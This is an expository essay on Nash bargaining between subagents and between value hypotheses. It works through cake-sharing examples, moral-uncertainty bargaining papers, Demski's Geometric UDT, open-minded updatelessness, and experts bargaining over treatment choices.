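These are the implied weights. With equal bargaining power, the subagent that gains less, measured in its own units, has the larger weight. After observing $o$, the agent multiplies each weight by $P_i(o)$, as it would under any other Pareto optimal policy.

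The table shows how this affects Bob in the cake example, where the owners have equal bargaining power. It compares the products of their gains from two disagreement points. In the first, neither gets any cake without an agreement, and in the second, each can insist on half.

| Disagreement point | Colour rule | Even rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 27 × 27 = 729 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| (20, 20) | 7 × 7 = 49 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

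No other plan or mixture does better than the colour rule. The two expectations never add up to more than 54, and two positive numbers with that sum have the largest product when they are equal. In the second case, the gains add up to at most 14, so their largest possible product is 49.

The implied weights are equal in both cases. If the sensor shows red, they become 90% for Alice and 10% for Bob, and Alice gets the whole cake. Bob gets none even in the case where he could have insisted on half, because he gave up that half for a policy he expected to be worth 27. His disagreement point set a minimum only on what he expected before the sensor reading, so it gives him no claim to any cake afterwards.

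Bargaining therefore preserves a minority only if the parties add some condition to it. They could bargain after the sensor reading, when they have nothing left to bet on. They could let each subagent fall back on its disagreement point after every observation, so that Bob could still claim his half after a red reading. Or they could limit what subagents may trade, for instance by ruling out any policy that makes Bob's cake depend on the colour. This restriction leaves only the three plans that ignore the sensor and mixtures of them. With no cake as the disagreement point, the formula then selects the even rule.

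### Who bargains, and with how much power

The formula needs a list of parties, an exponent for each and a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, examined these choices for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat each theory as a party and use the person's credence (degree of belief) in it as its exponent.

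The result should not depend on how we count the parties. Under a simpler approach, which philosophers call "my favourite theory", a person follows whichever theory they have the highest credence in. If they have 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another, they follow the second. But if we divide the second into two versions with 30% each, the first becomes the favourite, even if the two versions agree about every option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the weighted Nash formula avoids this problem. Identical parties have the same gain $x$, and $x^{0.3}x^{0.3}=x^{0.6}$, so dividing a party in two doesn't change the result.

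This works only if the copies split the original's exponent between them. If every party had an equal exponent, adding a copy of Bob would raise his side's share of the bargaining power from a half to two thirds. The result also covers only exact copies, so it offers little help with a neural network. Lee and colleagues proved that a modeller can divide a network into many different sets of components, and someone would still have to decide which components to include and how much power each should have.

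Treutlein shows that when there are three or more parties, a group of them can sometimes all do better by leaving the Nash bargain and cooperating among themselves. Nations could leave in this way, but parts of a single mind might be unable to.

A party's exponent doesn't determine its share of the agent's resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that someone with 30% credence in a theory should spend 30% of their resources as it recommends, but show that applying this literally can be disastrous. In one of their cases, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and you have bricks for blocking the shafts. You have 50% credence in a theory that values all the animals equally and 50% in one that values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. Saving the giraffes is worth 10 on both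 theories, while saving the canaries is worth 20 on the first and 5 on the second. If you block neither shaft, some of each survive, which is worth 16 on the first theory and 8 on the second. If you apply the intuition literally and divide your bricks between the shafts, all the animals die.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose imagining a representative for each theory and asking what the representatives would do if they could coordinate. With equal exponents and a disagreement point of zero, the Nash product is 128 for leaving both shafts open and 100 for blocking either one. The Nash bargain is therefore to leave both open, a compromise that neither theory ranks first.

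### Choosing the disagreement point

For two nations considering a joint AI system, the disagreement point is a forecast of what each would do alone. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to parties that can threaten each other. Treutlein shows that a disagreement point based on threats can lead to a worse outcome than if all the parties had pursued their own goals.

Moral theories in one person's head don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if negotiation failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several substitutes for that outcome, including the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that selects each theory's top-ranked option with probability equal to the person's credence in that theory, and a fixed reference point such as doing nothing.

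One of their examples shows that the choice matters. Abdullah runs a grant programme and has four applications. We can suppose he is equally torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All sentient creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
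| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

Without the migraine application, the worst results for the two theories are 10 and 0. From that disagreement point, disease eradication has the largest product of gains, 5 × 9 = 45. With the application, the worst results are −50 and 0, and cash has the larger product, 60 × 10 = 600 against 65 × 9 = 585. The migraine application changes who gets the money even though neither theory would fund it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to take each theory's worst result from only the Pareto optimal options, which exclude the migraine research.

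Parties may also lie about their disagreement points. Critch warns that Alice could exaggerate what she would get without a deal to win a higher priority. Suppose neither owner would get any cake without a deal, but Alice convinces Bob that she would get 26. The formula then gives her the whole cake on red and half of it on green, because the product of the apparent gains is 3 × 18 = 54, compared with 1 × 27 = 27 under the colour rule. Her expectation rises from 27 to 29, and Bob's falls from 27 to 18.

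A badly chosen disagreement point can give control to a theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who doubts that insects are sentient but devotes almost all her time and money to them because there are so many. They find that Nash bargaining resists this kind of fanaticism better than a weighted average does, but not completely. Suppose two theories have credences of 99% and 1% and favour different options, and each values its own option one unit above the other. Suppose also that disagreement would be no worse for the 1% theory than its rival's option, but more than 99 units worse for the 99% theory than its rival's option. The formula then selects the 1% theory's option, because the 99% theory gains so much from any agreement that its implied weight falls below its rival's.

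### One large bargain or several small ones

The main alternative to bargaining under moral uncertainty is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which is the average value that the theories give an option, weighted by credence in each theory. This requires a common scale for the theories' values, which Nash bargaining does not. One way to create it is to adjust each theory's numbers to have the same range or variance across the options. Treutlein objects that maximizing the average of these adjusted values can leave a party worse off than having no deal. In his example, this method selects an outcome worth −1 to one player and 3 to the other, when both could have had 0 without an agreement. The objection has less force for moral theories, since they have no option of leaving the bargain, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the adjusted average as their main standard of comparison.

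They prefer the average partly because the Nash formula can give different answers depending on how we group decisions. Suppose Jenny must make two choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a charitable budget on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping homeless people. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table lists the values for total utilitarianism first.

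| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduce extinction risk** | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| **Help homeless people** | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over these choices separately, with each theory's worst result as its disagreement point, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each choice. Her plan then has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both choices together, the solution is to let two people die and reduce extinction risk, a plan worth 9 on both theories. Nobody can bargain over a lifetime's decisions all at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that any smaller grouping would be arbitrary. Averaging the theories' values gives the same answer whether the choices are made separately or together, as long as every theory treats the two issues as separable.

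The same kind of grouping makes the colour rule possible. A policy for the robot combines a decision for red with a decision for green, so the owners can trade one for the other. Bargaining over everything at once allows a good compromise between Jenny's two theories and lets Alice and Bob bet.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the formula treats chance. James wants to divide his donations between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare because he doesn't know which matters more. With equal credences, suitable disagreement points and values that rise in proportion to spending, the formula supports an even split. But it gives an equally high score to tossing a coin to decide which cause gets all the money, because the expected utilities are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss.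 Bob could likewise object that the formula scores a gamble as highly as a guaranteed share with the same expected utility.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach was worse than at least one version of the average. But in the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they called it an open question which of the two is better.

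### Paying in weights

Parties can often reach a better bargain if one can compensate the other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* considers tokens worth far more to Bob than to Alice. In an example from the essay's discussion, Alice can exchange each of 100 tokens for a cent, while Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash bargain gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob can pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and they split the $1 billion equally. One reader objected that this gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate. The essay's author replied that Bob's advantage was pure luck, and that if he had paid to acquire it, he should recover his costs before they divided the rest.

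The essay suggests that subagents could compensate each other with weight instead of money. It builds on Critch's model, in which bets already shift weight between subagents. The subagents would replace the weighted sum with a Nash product, define what each would get without a trade, and include transfers of weight among their options.

If subagents are bargaining over complete policies, transferring weight to each other gives them no new options, because the behaviour that results from any set of weights is a policy they could have chosen directly. Money does add options, because Bob's payment gives Alice something that no division of the tokens could.

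Subagents that bargain over one decision at a time could benefit from trading bargaining power between decisions. Jenny's two theories each start with half the bargaining power in both choices. Suppose utilitarianism gives up its half in the choice between killing and letting die, and receives the other theory's half in the choice between charities. The two bargains then produce the compromise worth 9 on both theories.

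However, the agent's best action changes only when the weights cross certain thresholds, which makes weight awkward to trade. A subagent that can trade its influence could also bet it on a forecast. To keep a minority from losing all its influence this way, the agreement would have to set aside some that the minority cannot trade.

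## Geometric UDT: bargaining between hypotheses

In *Geometric UDT*, published in November 2025, Abram Demski applies the Nash bargain to a machine that doesn't know which values are right. The parties to the bargain are the machine's hypotheses about what people want, and each is guaranteed a minimum. "UDT" stands for updateless decision theory, which comes from the researcher Wei Dai. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, even after seeing evidence that favours departing from it.

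The counterfactual mugging thought experiment shows why an agent might want to be updateless. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, but once you have seen tails, paying only loses you $100. An updateless agent still pays, because it follows the policy that was best before the toss. An agent that updates on the coin refuses, even though before the toss it would have wanted to bind itself to pay. If it could rewrite itself, it would have a reason to become updateless.

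An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, since a policy may specify different actions after different observations. The discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes how the agent uses its prior to judge in advance whether letting a later action depend on later information would do more good than harm. Usually it would, but Demski's example shows how this judgment can go wrong.

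### Puppies and rainbows

Human values are too complicated to write down, so the designers of a very powerful machine might want it to learn them. Suppose the designers have concluded that people value either puppies or rainbows, and consider the two equally likely. The machine will learn which is right within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to produce, and 0 if they value rainbows.

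The machine has four policies. Each pair in the table gives a policy's value under the puppy hypothesis, then under the rainbow hypothesis. An updateless machine that gives the two hypotheses even odds chooses the policy with the highest average value.

| Policy | Each hypothesis cares about its own world | Average | Each cares about both worlds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn: puppies in puppy-world, rainbows in rainbow-world | 90, 100 | 95 | 90, 100 | 95 |
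| Always rainbows | 0, 100 | 50 | 0, 200 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 90, 0 | 45 | 180, 0 | 90 |
| Swap: rainbows in puppy-world, puppies in rainbow-world | 0, 0 | 0 | 90, 100 | 95 |

When each hypothesis cares only about its own world, the policy of learning scores 95 and the next best policy scores 50. The machine therefore makes whatever people turn out to want, so being updateless does no harm in this case.

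The result changes if the puppy hypothesis also assigns value to puppies in rainbow-world, where people don't want them, and the rainbow hypothesis likewise assigns value to rainbows in puppy-world. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, named such hypotheses "nosy neighbours". If they give both worlds equal weight, always making rainbows beats learning by 100 to 95. Even if the machine sees overwhelming evidence that people love puppies, it will keep making rainbows. More evidence won't change this, because the machine allowed for every possible observation when it chose the policy.

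Demski argues that it can make sense to care about a world that doesn't exist, because the real world contains facts about what would have happened there. Someone might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, for example, and mathematics alone may contain a good enough description of it. People already have nosy values if they care about patterns in the Game of Life, a mathematical system of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, even when no computer is running it. Beliefs can also give an agent a reason to care about another world. In puppy-world, Omega might simulate rainbow-world and create or destroy real puppies depending on what the machine does there.

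The designers could give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski objects that human values may well be nosy. One reader suggested that the machine could simply match the values it observes around it instead of doing what is best across all worlds. This would restore learning but rule out exchanges between worlds that people with nosy values might welcome.

### A floor under each hypothesis

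Demski's remedy is to let the hypotheses bargain, with the policy of an agent that updates normally as their disagreement point. If we call that policy $\pi_0$, the machine looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\prod_h \big(E[U\mid h;\pi]-E[U\mid h;\pi_0]\big)$$

where $E[U\mid h;\pi]$ is the utility expected from $\pi$ if hypothesis $h$ is right. An agent that updates would learn what people want and make it, so the puppy hypothesis has a floor of 90 and the rainbow hypothesis a floor of 100.

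When both hypotheses care about both worlds equally, they have nothing to trade. Always making puppies would raise the puppy hypothesis to 180 but leave the other with nothing, and always making rainbows would do the reverse. The four policies lie on a straight line when graphed, so no mixture of them can help one hypothesis without hurting the other. The machine therefore stays with learning, which gives the pair 90 and 100. The swap gives the same values, so the machine also needs a rule to keep to the disagreement point unless it can improve on it.

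Now suppose each good is twice as plentiful in the other's world. The swap, which fills rainbow-world with puppies and puppy-world with rainbows, now raises the puppy hypothesis's value from 90 to 180 and the rainbow hypothesis's value from 100 to 200. The product of their gains is 90 × 100 = 9,000, and no other policy or mixture gives a higher product. The machine will make rainbows if it finds itself in puppy-world, in exchange for the puppies it would have made in rainbow-world.

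Ordinary UDT would also choose this swap, which averages 190 against 150 for always making rainbows. The two procedures choose differently if we multiply all the rainbow hypothesis's values by ten. Always making rainbows then averages 1,500 and the swap only 1,090, so ordinary UDT makes only rainbows and leaves the puppy hypothesis with nothing. An agent that updates would still learn, which gives the hypotheses values of 90 and 1,000. The bargain still selects the swap, which gives them 180 and 2,000, so both do better than they would with an agent that updates.

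Another reader of the essay pointed out that the formula needs a precaution, because two losses multiply to a positive number. When each hypothesis cares only about its own world, the swap gives them losses of 90 and 100. A machine that only maximized the product would choose the swap, which scores 9,000, over learning, which scores zero. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an essay from December 2025, describes the same problem for Nash bargaining in general. This is why Nash bargainers consider only policies that leave nobody below their disagreement point.

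Demski also considers raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, so that the result depends less on how the designers divide the prior into hypotheses. Changing the units of the gains doesn't change the Nash bargain, so this weighting doesn't favour unlikely hypotheses when the gains are smaller than one, which was the same reader's worry.

### What the floor guarantees

The disagreement point is what each hypothesis could expect if people had built a machine that updates normally. People might really build such a machine, so this point is less arbitrary than the ones available to moral theories in one person's head. It also doesn't reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes a rule under which a party can demand $500 just by having an option that its rival would pay $1,000 to avoid. The essay recommends a fallback that each party would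 really choose if negotiations failed. An updating agent meets this standard because it acts on its current beliefs and isn't trying to extract concessions.

However, the floor applies only to a hypothesis's expected utility before the evidence arrives, like Bob's claim to half the cake. Suppose the machine's test of human values is wrong 10% of the time, and each hypothesis counts only utility in its own world. An updating agent that maximizes expected utility will act on the test result, so the puppy hypothesis has a floor of 0.9 × 90 = 81. If people love puppies but the test indicates that they love rainbows, the machine makes rainbows and the puppy hypothesis gets nothing.

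Demski also suggests a gentler kind of updating agent, which uses Thompson sampling. It picks a hypothesis at random, with odds equal to the hypotheses' current probabilities, and acts on it. After the misleading test, it would still make puppies 10% of the time. But if further evidence reduced the puppy hypothesis's probability to one in a thousand, its chance of control would fall to the same level. Either kind of updating agent gives a hypothesis less after seeing evidence against it. The bargain protects a hypothesis from losing out because another good takes fewer resources to produce, but not from losing out because it predicts badly.

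The guarantee also relies on each hypothesis describing people's values correctly. When the hypotheses swap, people who love puppies get a universe of rainbows. In return, the machine would have made twice as many puppies in a world where people loved rainbows. This is a good deal for the puppy lovers if they care about that other world as much as their own, and a terrible one if they don't. The designers could add the hypothesis that people care about puppies only in their own world. This hypothesis would veto the swap if the machine could not tell the two kinds of puppy lover apart.

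### The fair prior and the honest prior

Like any Pareto optimal policy, the bargain maximizes a weighted sum of expectations, and we can read the weights as a prior. Demski concludes that the machine still maximizes expected utility and still follows UDT, but with a different prior from the one its designers believe. He calls the designers' prior the "honest prior" and the one implied by the bargain the "fair prior". His proposal is more conservative than Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality, which inspired its name but gives up the independence axiom.

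The fair prior weights each hypothesis in inverse proportion to its gain. In the example where rainbows are worth ten times as much, the hypotheses gain 90 and 1,000, so their weights are proportional to 1/90 and 1/1,000. The fair prior therefore puts about 92% on puppies, although the designers think puppies and rainbows equally likely. With these weights, the swap scores about 330 and each single-good policy scores about 248.

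In the discussion of his essay, Demski remarks that probabilities in UDT are more like a measure of how much the agent cares about each possible branch of events, so the 92% is not a forecast. The fair prior also depends on the available policies and the disagreement point, so nobody can write it down before working out the bargain.

In the example where the hypotheses have nothing to trade, the fair prior has to put exactly 10/19 (about 53%) on puppies, which makes all four policies tie. With a slightly lower weight on puppies, the machine would always make rainbows, and with a slightly higher one, it would always make puppies. So no prior makes the machine strictly prefer learning, and the designers have to add the preference for the disagreement point by hand.

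Fairness lowers the designers' expected value under the honest prior, from 1,500 to 1,090 in the example with valuable rainbows and from 100 to 95 when there is nothing to trade. An agent that judged its own design by the honest prior would therefore want to replace the bargain with ordinary UDT. An agent "tiles" if it keeps its properties when it can change itself or build successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched the first tiling results for several versions of UDT, some months before Demski proposed the bargain. An agent that bargains would probably tile only if it also used the fair prior to evaluate changes to itself.

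### Is making rainbows a mistake?

The commenter cousin_it, whose conversation with Demski had inspired the essay, thought the machine was right to make rainbows. If neither hypothesis cares which world we are in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The result looks wrong, cousin_it suggested, because the example leaves out real people's desire to settle the question by a process they trust, which a well-built machine would follow instead of averaging over the possible answers.

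Demski replied that the answer depends on what the even odds mean. If people care about puppies and rainbows equally, he agrees that the machine should make rainbows. But the odds may reflect uncertainty about what people actually value. In that case, one hypothesis is correct, and if it is the puppy hypothesis, always making rainbows is a catastrophe that the machine could have avoided.

cousin_it thought this reply worked only if the hypotheses were not nosy. Demski answered with a comparison to frequentist statistics, which looks for methods that perform well whatever the unknown quantity turns out to be. He likewise wanted a guarantee that would hold whatever people's true values are. He saw the crux as whether to maximize expected utility according to our explicit uncertainty, or to choose what we know is better by our true values even though we don't know what those values are.

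The second option is available only when the bargain is compared with an agent that updates. The bargain never does worse than that agent on any hypothesis, but it can do worse than ordinary UDT. If people value rainbows in both worlds, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them, while learning is worth only 100. Demski comes close to conceding the point in an earlier draft that he posted below his reply. He accepts there that the value of tying the machine's aims to ours depends on our values not being nosy, and the draft breaks off as he begins to offer another justification.

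Under the example's assumptions, cousin_it is right about expected utility. The case for the bargain must be that people would accept a slightly lower average so that the machine never ignores what they turn out to value. Many probably would when the average differs by 5 and the worst case by 90, but this preference about risk and fairness is not part of the honest prior.

### Hypotheses that want opposite things

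Suppose the machine also considers two hypotheses with exactly opposite utilities, one that people want as many statues as possible and one that they want as few as possible. The swap between puppies and rainbows doesn't affect statues, so neither statue hypothesis gains from it, and the product of all four gains is 90 × 100 × 0 × 0 = 0. Changing the number of statues wouldn't help, since any gain for one statue hypothesis would put the other below its floor. Every permitted policy scores zero, so the machine has no reason to prefer the swap to the disagreement point.

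Demski confirmed to a reader that a single opposed pair spoils the whole bargain. In this example, a simple fix is for the machine to leave out of the product any hypothesis that cannot gain, while still keeping it above its floor. The other two can then trade. Hypotheses that are almost opposite cause a different problem, because they may have only a tiny amount to gain, and doubling that gain would raise the product as much as doubling a large one.

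The repair fails if the machine considers so many hypotheses that every utility function has its exact opposite. No policy can then do better by one utility function without doing worse by another, and the machine can only do what an updating agent would do. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, which tends to produce very broad sets of hypotheses. He suggests requiring Pareto optimality only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, which the designers would choose so that it almost certainly included human values. The hypotheses outside the coalition would presumably lose their guarantee, and the designers would need to know a good deal about human values before the machine had learned them.

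### From open-minded updatelessness to a bargain

The proposal grew out of an idea about agents that commit too early. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes an agent that makes a plan and then thinks of a possibility it had never considered. The paper's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. One driver knows that her opponent can predict her, so she commits to never swerving and expects the opponent to give way. Her payoff is 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash.

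The opponent keeps going, and the driver realizes for the first time that some opponents are reckless and never swerve. A closed-minded updateless agent would ignore this discovery and stick to its plan. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with if it had known about reckless opponents, then follows the best policy under that prior. If the driver would have given recklessness a probability above 10%, she swerves. She revises her prior to include the new possibility, but unlike in ordinary updating, she doesn't condition it on the fact that her opponent kept going.

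A calculating opponent can exploit this by driving straight at her, which makes her think of reckless drivers. She then swerves and gets −1, when a stubborn driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that its revised prior recommends. They prefer to follow the revised prior and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

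They left open how to choose the revised prior, and whether agents should be open-minded about their values too. Demski took up the first question in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He argued that an agent must start with a broad prior to learn, but that a broad prior is dangerous for an updateless agent. Suppose such an agent assigns a 50% chance to Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act like an updating agent. The agent may then refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth, however certain it becomes that it is on Earth, because it keeps its original weight on Lizard World where an ordinary agent would lower that weight in response to evidence.

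Garrabrant and Diffractor had each suggested that the possibilities should bargain with one another, and Demski tried this on a repeated mugging. Omega asks for $100 up to five times but tosses the coin only once, and you start with $500. If your final wealth on heads and on tails is what the two branches bargain over, with a disagreement point of zero, you should pay twice:

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
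|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

An agent that maximized expected wealth with a fair coin would pay all five times. It would be willing to stop at two only if it thought the odds against heads were exactly 100 to 1, so here too the bargain replaces the agent's 50% probability of heads with a very different one, about 1%.

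Under the disagreement point that Demski adopted in 2025, the machine would not make even those two payments. An agent that updates never pays, so each branch has a floor of $500, and any payment puts the tails branch below it. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, the machine refuses the mugging that makes updatelessness attractive. In his 2024 essay, Demski noted that the branch that pays gets nothing in return, and he could only imagine it agreeing as part of some larger deal. The designers could put both results of the coin inside one hypothesis, and paying would then raise that hypothesis's expected payoff, which averages over both results. Whether the machine pays Omega therefore depends on how the designers divide its prior, and the proposal has no rule for doing that.

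One reader of the 2024 essay argued that no agent can both learn and remain perfectly updateless, and proposed keeping the prior for questions of physics but updating on questions of logic. The idea has attracted little work since then. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that Demski last edited in May 2026, lists the essays from 2023, 2024 and 2025 and nothing newer.

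## Shares that cannot be bet away

Both owners would like to bet their shares of the cake on the colour, so a Nash bargain is sure to leave Bob some cake only if something prevents this. The owners can wait to bargain until the robot has seen the colour, guarantee each owner a minimum benefit, or limit how much influence each may stake.

### Bargaining after each observation

Suppose the owners settle nothing in advance. The robot looks at the cake and only then works out the Nash bargain between them, using the same bargaining power for each owner every time. After observing $o$, it chooses the action $a$, or a random draw between actions, that makes

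$$\prod_i \big(E_i[U_i\mid o,a]-d_i\big)^{w_i}$$

as large as possible. The formula doesn't contain $P_i(o)$, so a subagent loses nothing by having thought the observation unlikely.

If the sensor shows red and disagreement would leave both owners without cake, cutting the cake in half gives a product of 20 × 20 = 400. Tossing a coin between cutting it and giving Alice all of it gives 25 × 10 = 250. The robot therefore cuts the cake. It does the same when the sensor shows green, so the owners end up with the even rule.

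A subagent with little bargaining power also keeps a share. If Alice has 90% of the power and Bob has 10%, the robot, whatever colour it sees, gives Alice the whole cake 70% of the time and splits it between them the other 30%. Bob's expected utility is 6. A robot that maximized a weighted sum of their utilities with the same weights would give him nothing.

This arrangement works only if nobody can make binding promises that depend on future observations. If today's bargain covered what the robot will do after tomorrow's sensor reading, Alice and Bob would use it to bet on the reading. Each bargain must therefore cover only the next action, and either owner must be free to reopen any wider agreement.

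### Floors and caps

A floor lets the owners plan ahead but rules out some plans. The policy must give each subagent at least a fixed benefit $f_i$ after every possible observation:

$$E_i[U_i\mid o,\pi(o)]\ge f_i \quad\text{for every } o$$

Suppose each owner has a floor of 10. On red, the best the robot can do for Alice is toss a fair coin between giving her the whole cake and cutting it, which is worth 25 to her and 10 to Bob. On green, it does the same for Bob. Alice expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, and so does Bob.

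| Floor for each owner | On red (Alice, Bob) | On green (Alice, Bob) | What each expects | Total, whatever the colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 0 | 0, 30 | 27 | 30 |
| 10 | 25, 10 | 10, 25 | 23.5 | 35 |
| 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20 | 40 |

Each unit of floor lowers each owner's expectation by 0.35. But it raises the total value they actually get, because half a cake for each owner is worth more in total than a whole cake for one and none for the other.

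The floor of 10 holds only until the coin lands, and the loser still gets nothing half the time. If the floor also had to hold after the coin toss, only the even rule would meet it, unless the robot could cut uneven slices. The owners also can't set floors as high as they like, because no plan gives both of them more than 20 after every colour. An agent can promise less to each subagent when more of them draw on the same resources.

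A cap limits how much influence a subagent may stake. Alice and Bob start with half the influence each, and Kelly bettors with their beliefs would each stake 80% of their share. If a cap lets them stake only 20% and the sensor shows red, Alice's weight rises to 60% and Bob's falls to 40%. The robot still cuts the cake, because Alice needs more than two thirds of the weight to get all of it. With a cap of 40%, her weight would reach 70% and she would get the whole cake. In this example, the colour bet is blocked completely if the cap is below a third and allowed in full if it is above.

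A cap on the size of each bet also fails to protect Bob against repeated losses. If he starts with half the influence and loses 20% of what he has twice in a row, he has 32% left, and Alice gets all of the next cake. A lasting guarantee requires a reserve that Bob can never stake, and the reserve has to exceed a third of the total influence to get him any cake. It also has to be protected from bets with outsiders, who might offer the owners the bet that their agreement forbids.

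### What experts lose by waiting for the data

Subagents that refuse to settle anything in advance may waste evidence. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) models a group of experts who want the same thing but start from different priors. One of its examples is the dispute over whether capital punishment deters murder. Estimates from statistical models that differ only in their plausible assumptions range from 20 lives saved per execution to 60 lives lost.

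Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo study experts who must choose a treatment, such as a drug or a public policy. If the experts fail to agree, the status quo continues. After a public dataset arrives, each expert updates by Bayes' rule, and the group adopts the Nash bargain. The paper compares this with bargaining before the data arrive, over a rule that assigns a treatment to every possible dataset.

One of their examples has two new treatments, each supported by a different expert. Each treatment improves on the status quo if its supporter is right about the world and does greater harm if the other expert is right. We will assume that the gain is 1 and the harm is 2, that each expert is 90% sure of their own theory, and that the data are three test results, each of which points to the correct theory 75% of the time.

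If the experts bargain in advance, they agree to adopt whichever treatment most of the results support. Their rule requires the evidence to be only 2 times as likely under one theory as under the other, where 2 is the harm divided by the gain, and a two-to-one split makes it 3 times as likely. If they bargain afterwards, the doubtful expert can insist on the status quo. That expert started with odds of 9 to 1 against the treatment, so the ratio has to exceed 2 × 9 = 18. Three matching results give 27, which is enough, but a two-to-one split gives only 3, so the group does nothing.

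The majority rule picks the right treatment about 84% of the time and has an expected value of 0.53, compared with 0.39 for waiting until after the data. These figures are the same whichever theory is true, so both experts lose by waiting, whatever they believe. Statisticians would call waiting inadmissible, because another procedure does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. If the two experts were completely certain of their theories, no amount of data would move the group from the status quo.

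Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that a group that bargains after seeing the data always reacts too weakly to them and always makes inadmissible decisions if there are two possible states of the world, the experts disagree, the data are informative and the range of available treatments is smooth enough. With more states, they prove a weaker result for two experts. If the experts disagree enough about what the data will show, both would prefer some advance agreement to bargaining afterwards.

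This happens because the timing of the bargain changes how the experts are weighted. If they bargain before seeing the data, the data shift weight towards the experts who predicted them best, as in any bargain over a whole policy. If they bargain afterwards, the weight on expert $i$'s updated beliefs is proportional to $1/G_i(s)$, where $G_i(s)$ is the gain over the status quo that the expert expects after seeing the data $s$. This weight doesn't depend on how well the expert predicted the data, and it is largest for the expert who then expects the smallest gain.

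Ignoring accuracy also lets Bob keep his half of the cake. He and Alice want different things, so his forecast is a poor reason to take away his share. The experts, however, all want the same thing, so none of them has a separate interest that a fixed share could protect. Guaranteeing a share to the worst forecaster among them only makes the group learn more slowly.

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo consider bargaining in advance ideal but doubt that many groups can manage it. The experts would have to plan for every dataset they might see and then refuse all requests to renegotiate. Some research bodies come close by requiring scientists to commit to a plan of analysis before a study begins.

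### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The owners' case is harder to judge than the experts' because both owners want the bet, so blocking it would overrule them. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argued for discounting such agreement. He wrote it in 1997, and it influenced economists for nearly two decades before a journal published it.

Mongin criticises the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. If everyone in a city wants a new bridge, he says, that alone doesn't settle the matter, since they may not have considered how the bridge will redirect trade. An impartial observer needs a reason to favour the bridge, and a preference alone isn't one. The observer therefore has to look at the grounds for people's preferences, and can adopt those grounds only if they are consistent with one another. Without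 shared reasons, he argues, people's agreement is spurious. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

Alice wants the colour rule because she expects red, and Bob wants it because he expects green. A robot that tried to adopt both reasons would have to believe that each colour was 90% likely. This can happen even when both owners reason perfectly from their own probabilities. Mongin assumes that everyone does, and he objects only to how the reasons differ across the group.

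On a strict reading of his test, the experts' agreement would also be spurious, since each supports the majority rule because they expect the data to prove them right. But an observer has an independent reason to endorse that rule, because it does better whichever theory is true. A useful test should distinguish this kind of agreement from the spurious kind.

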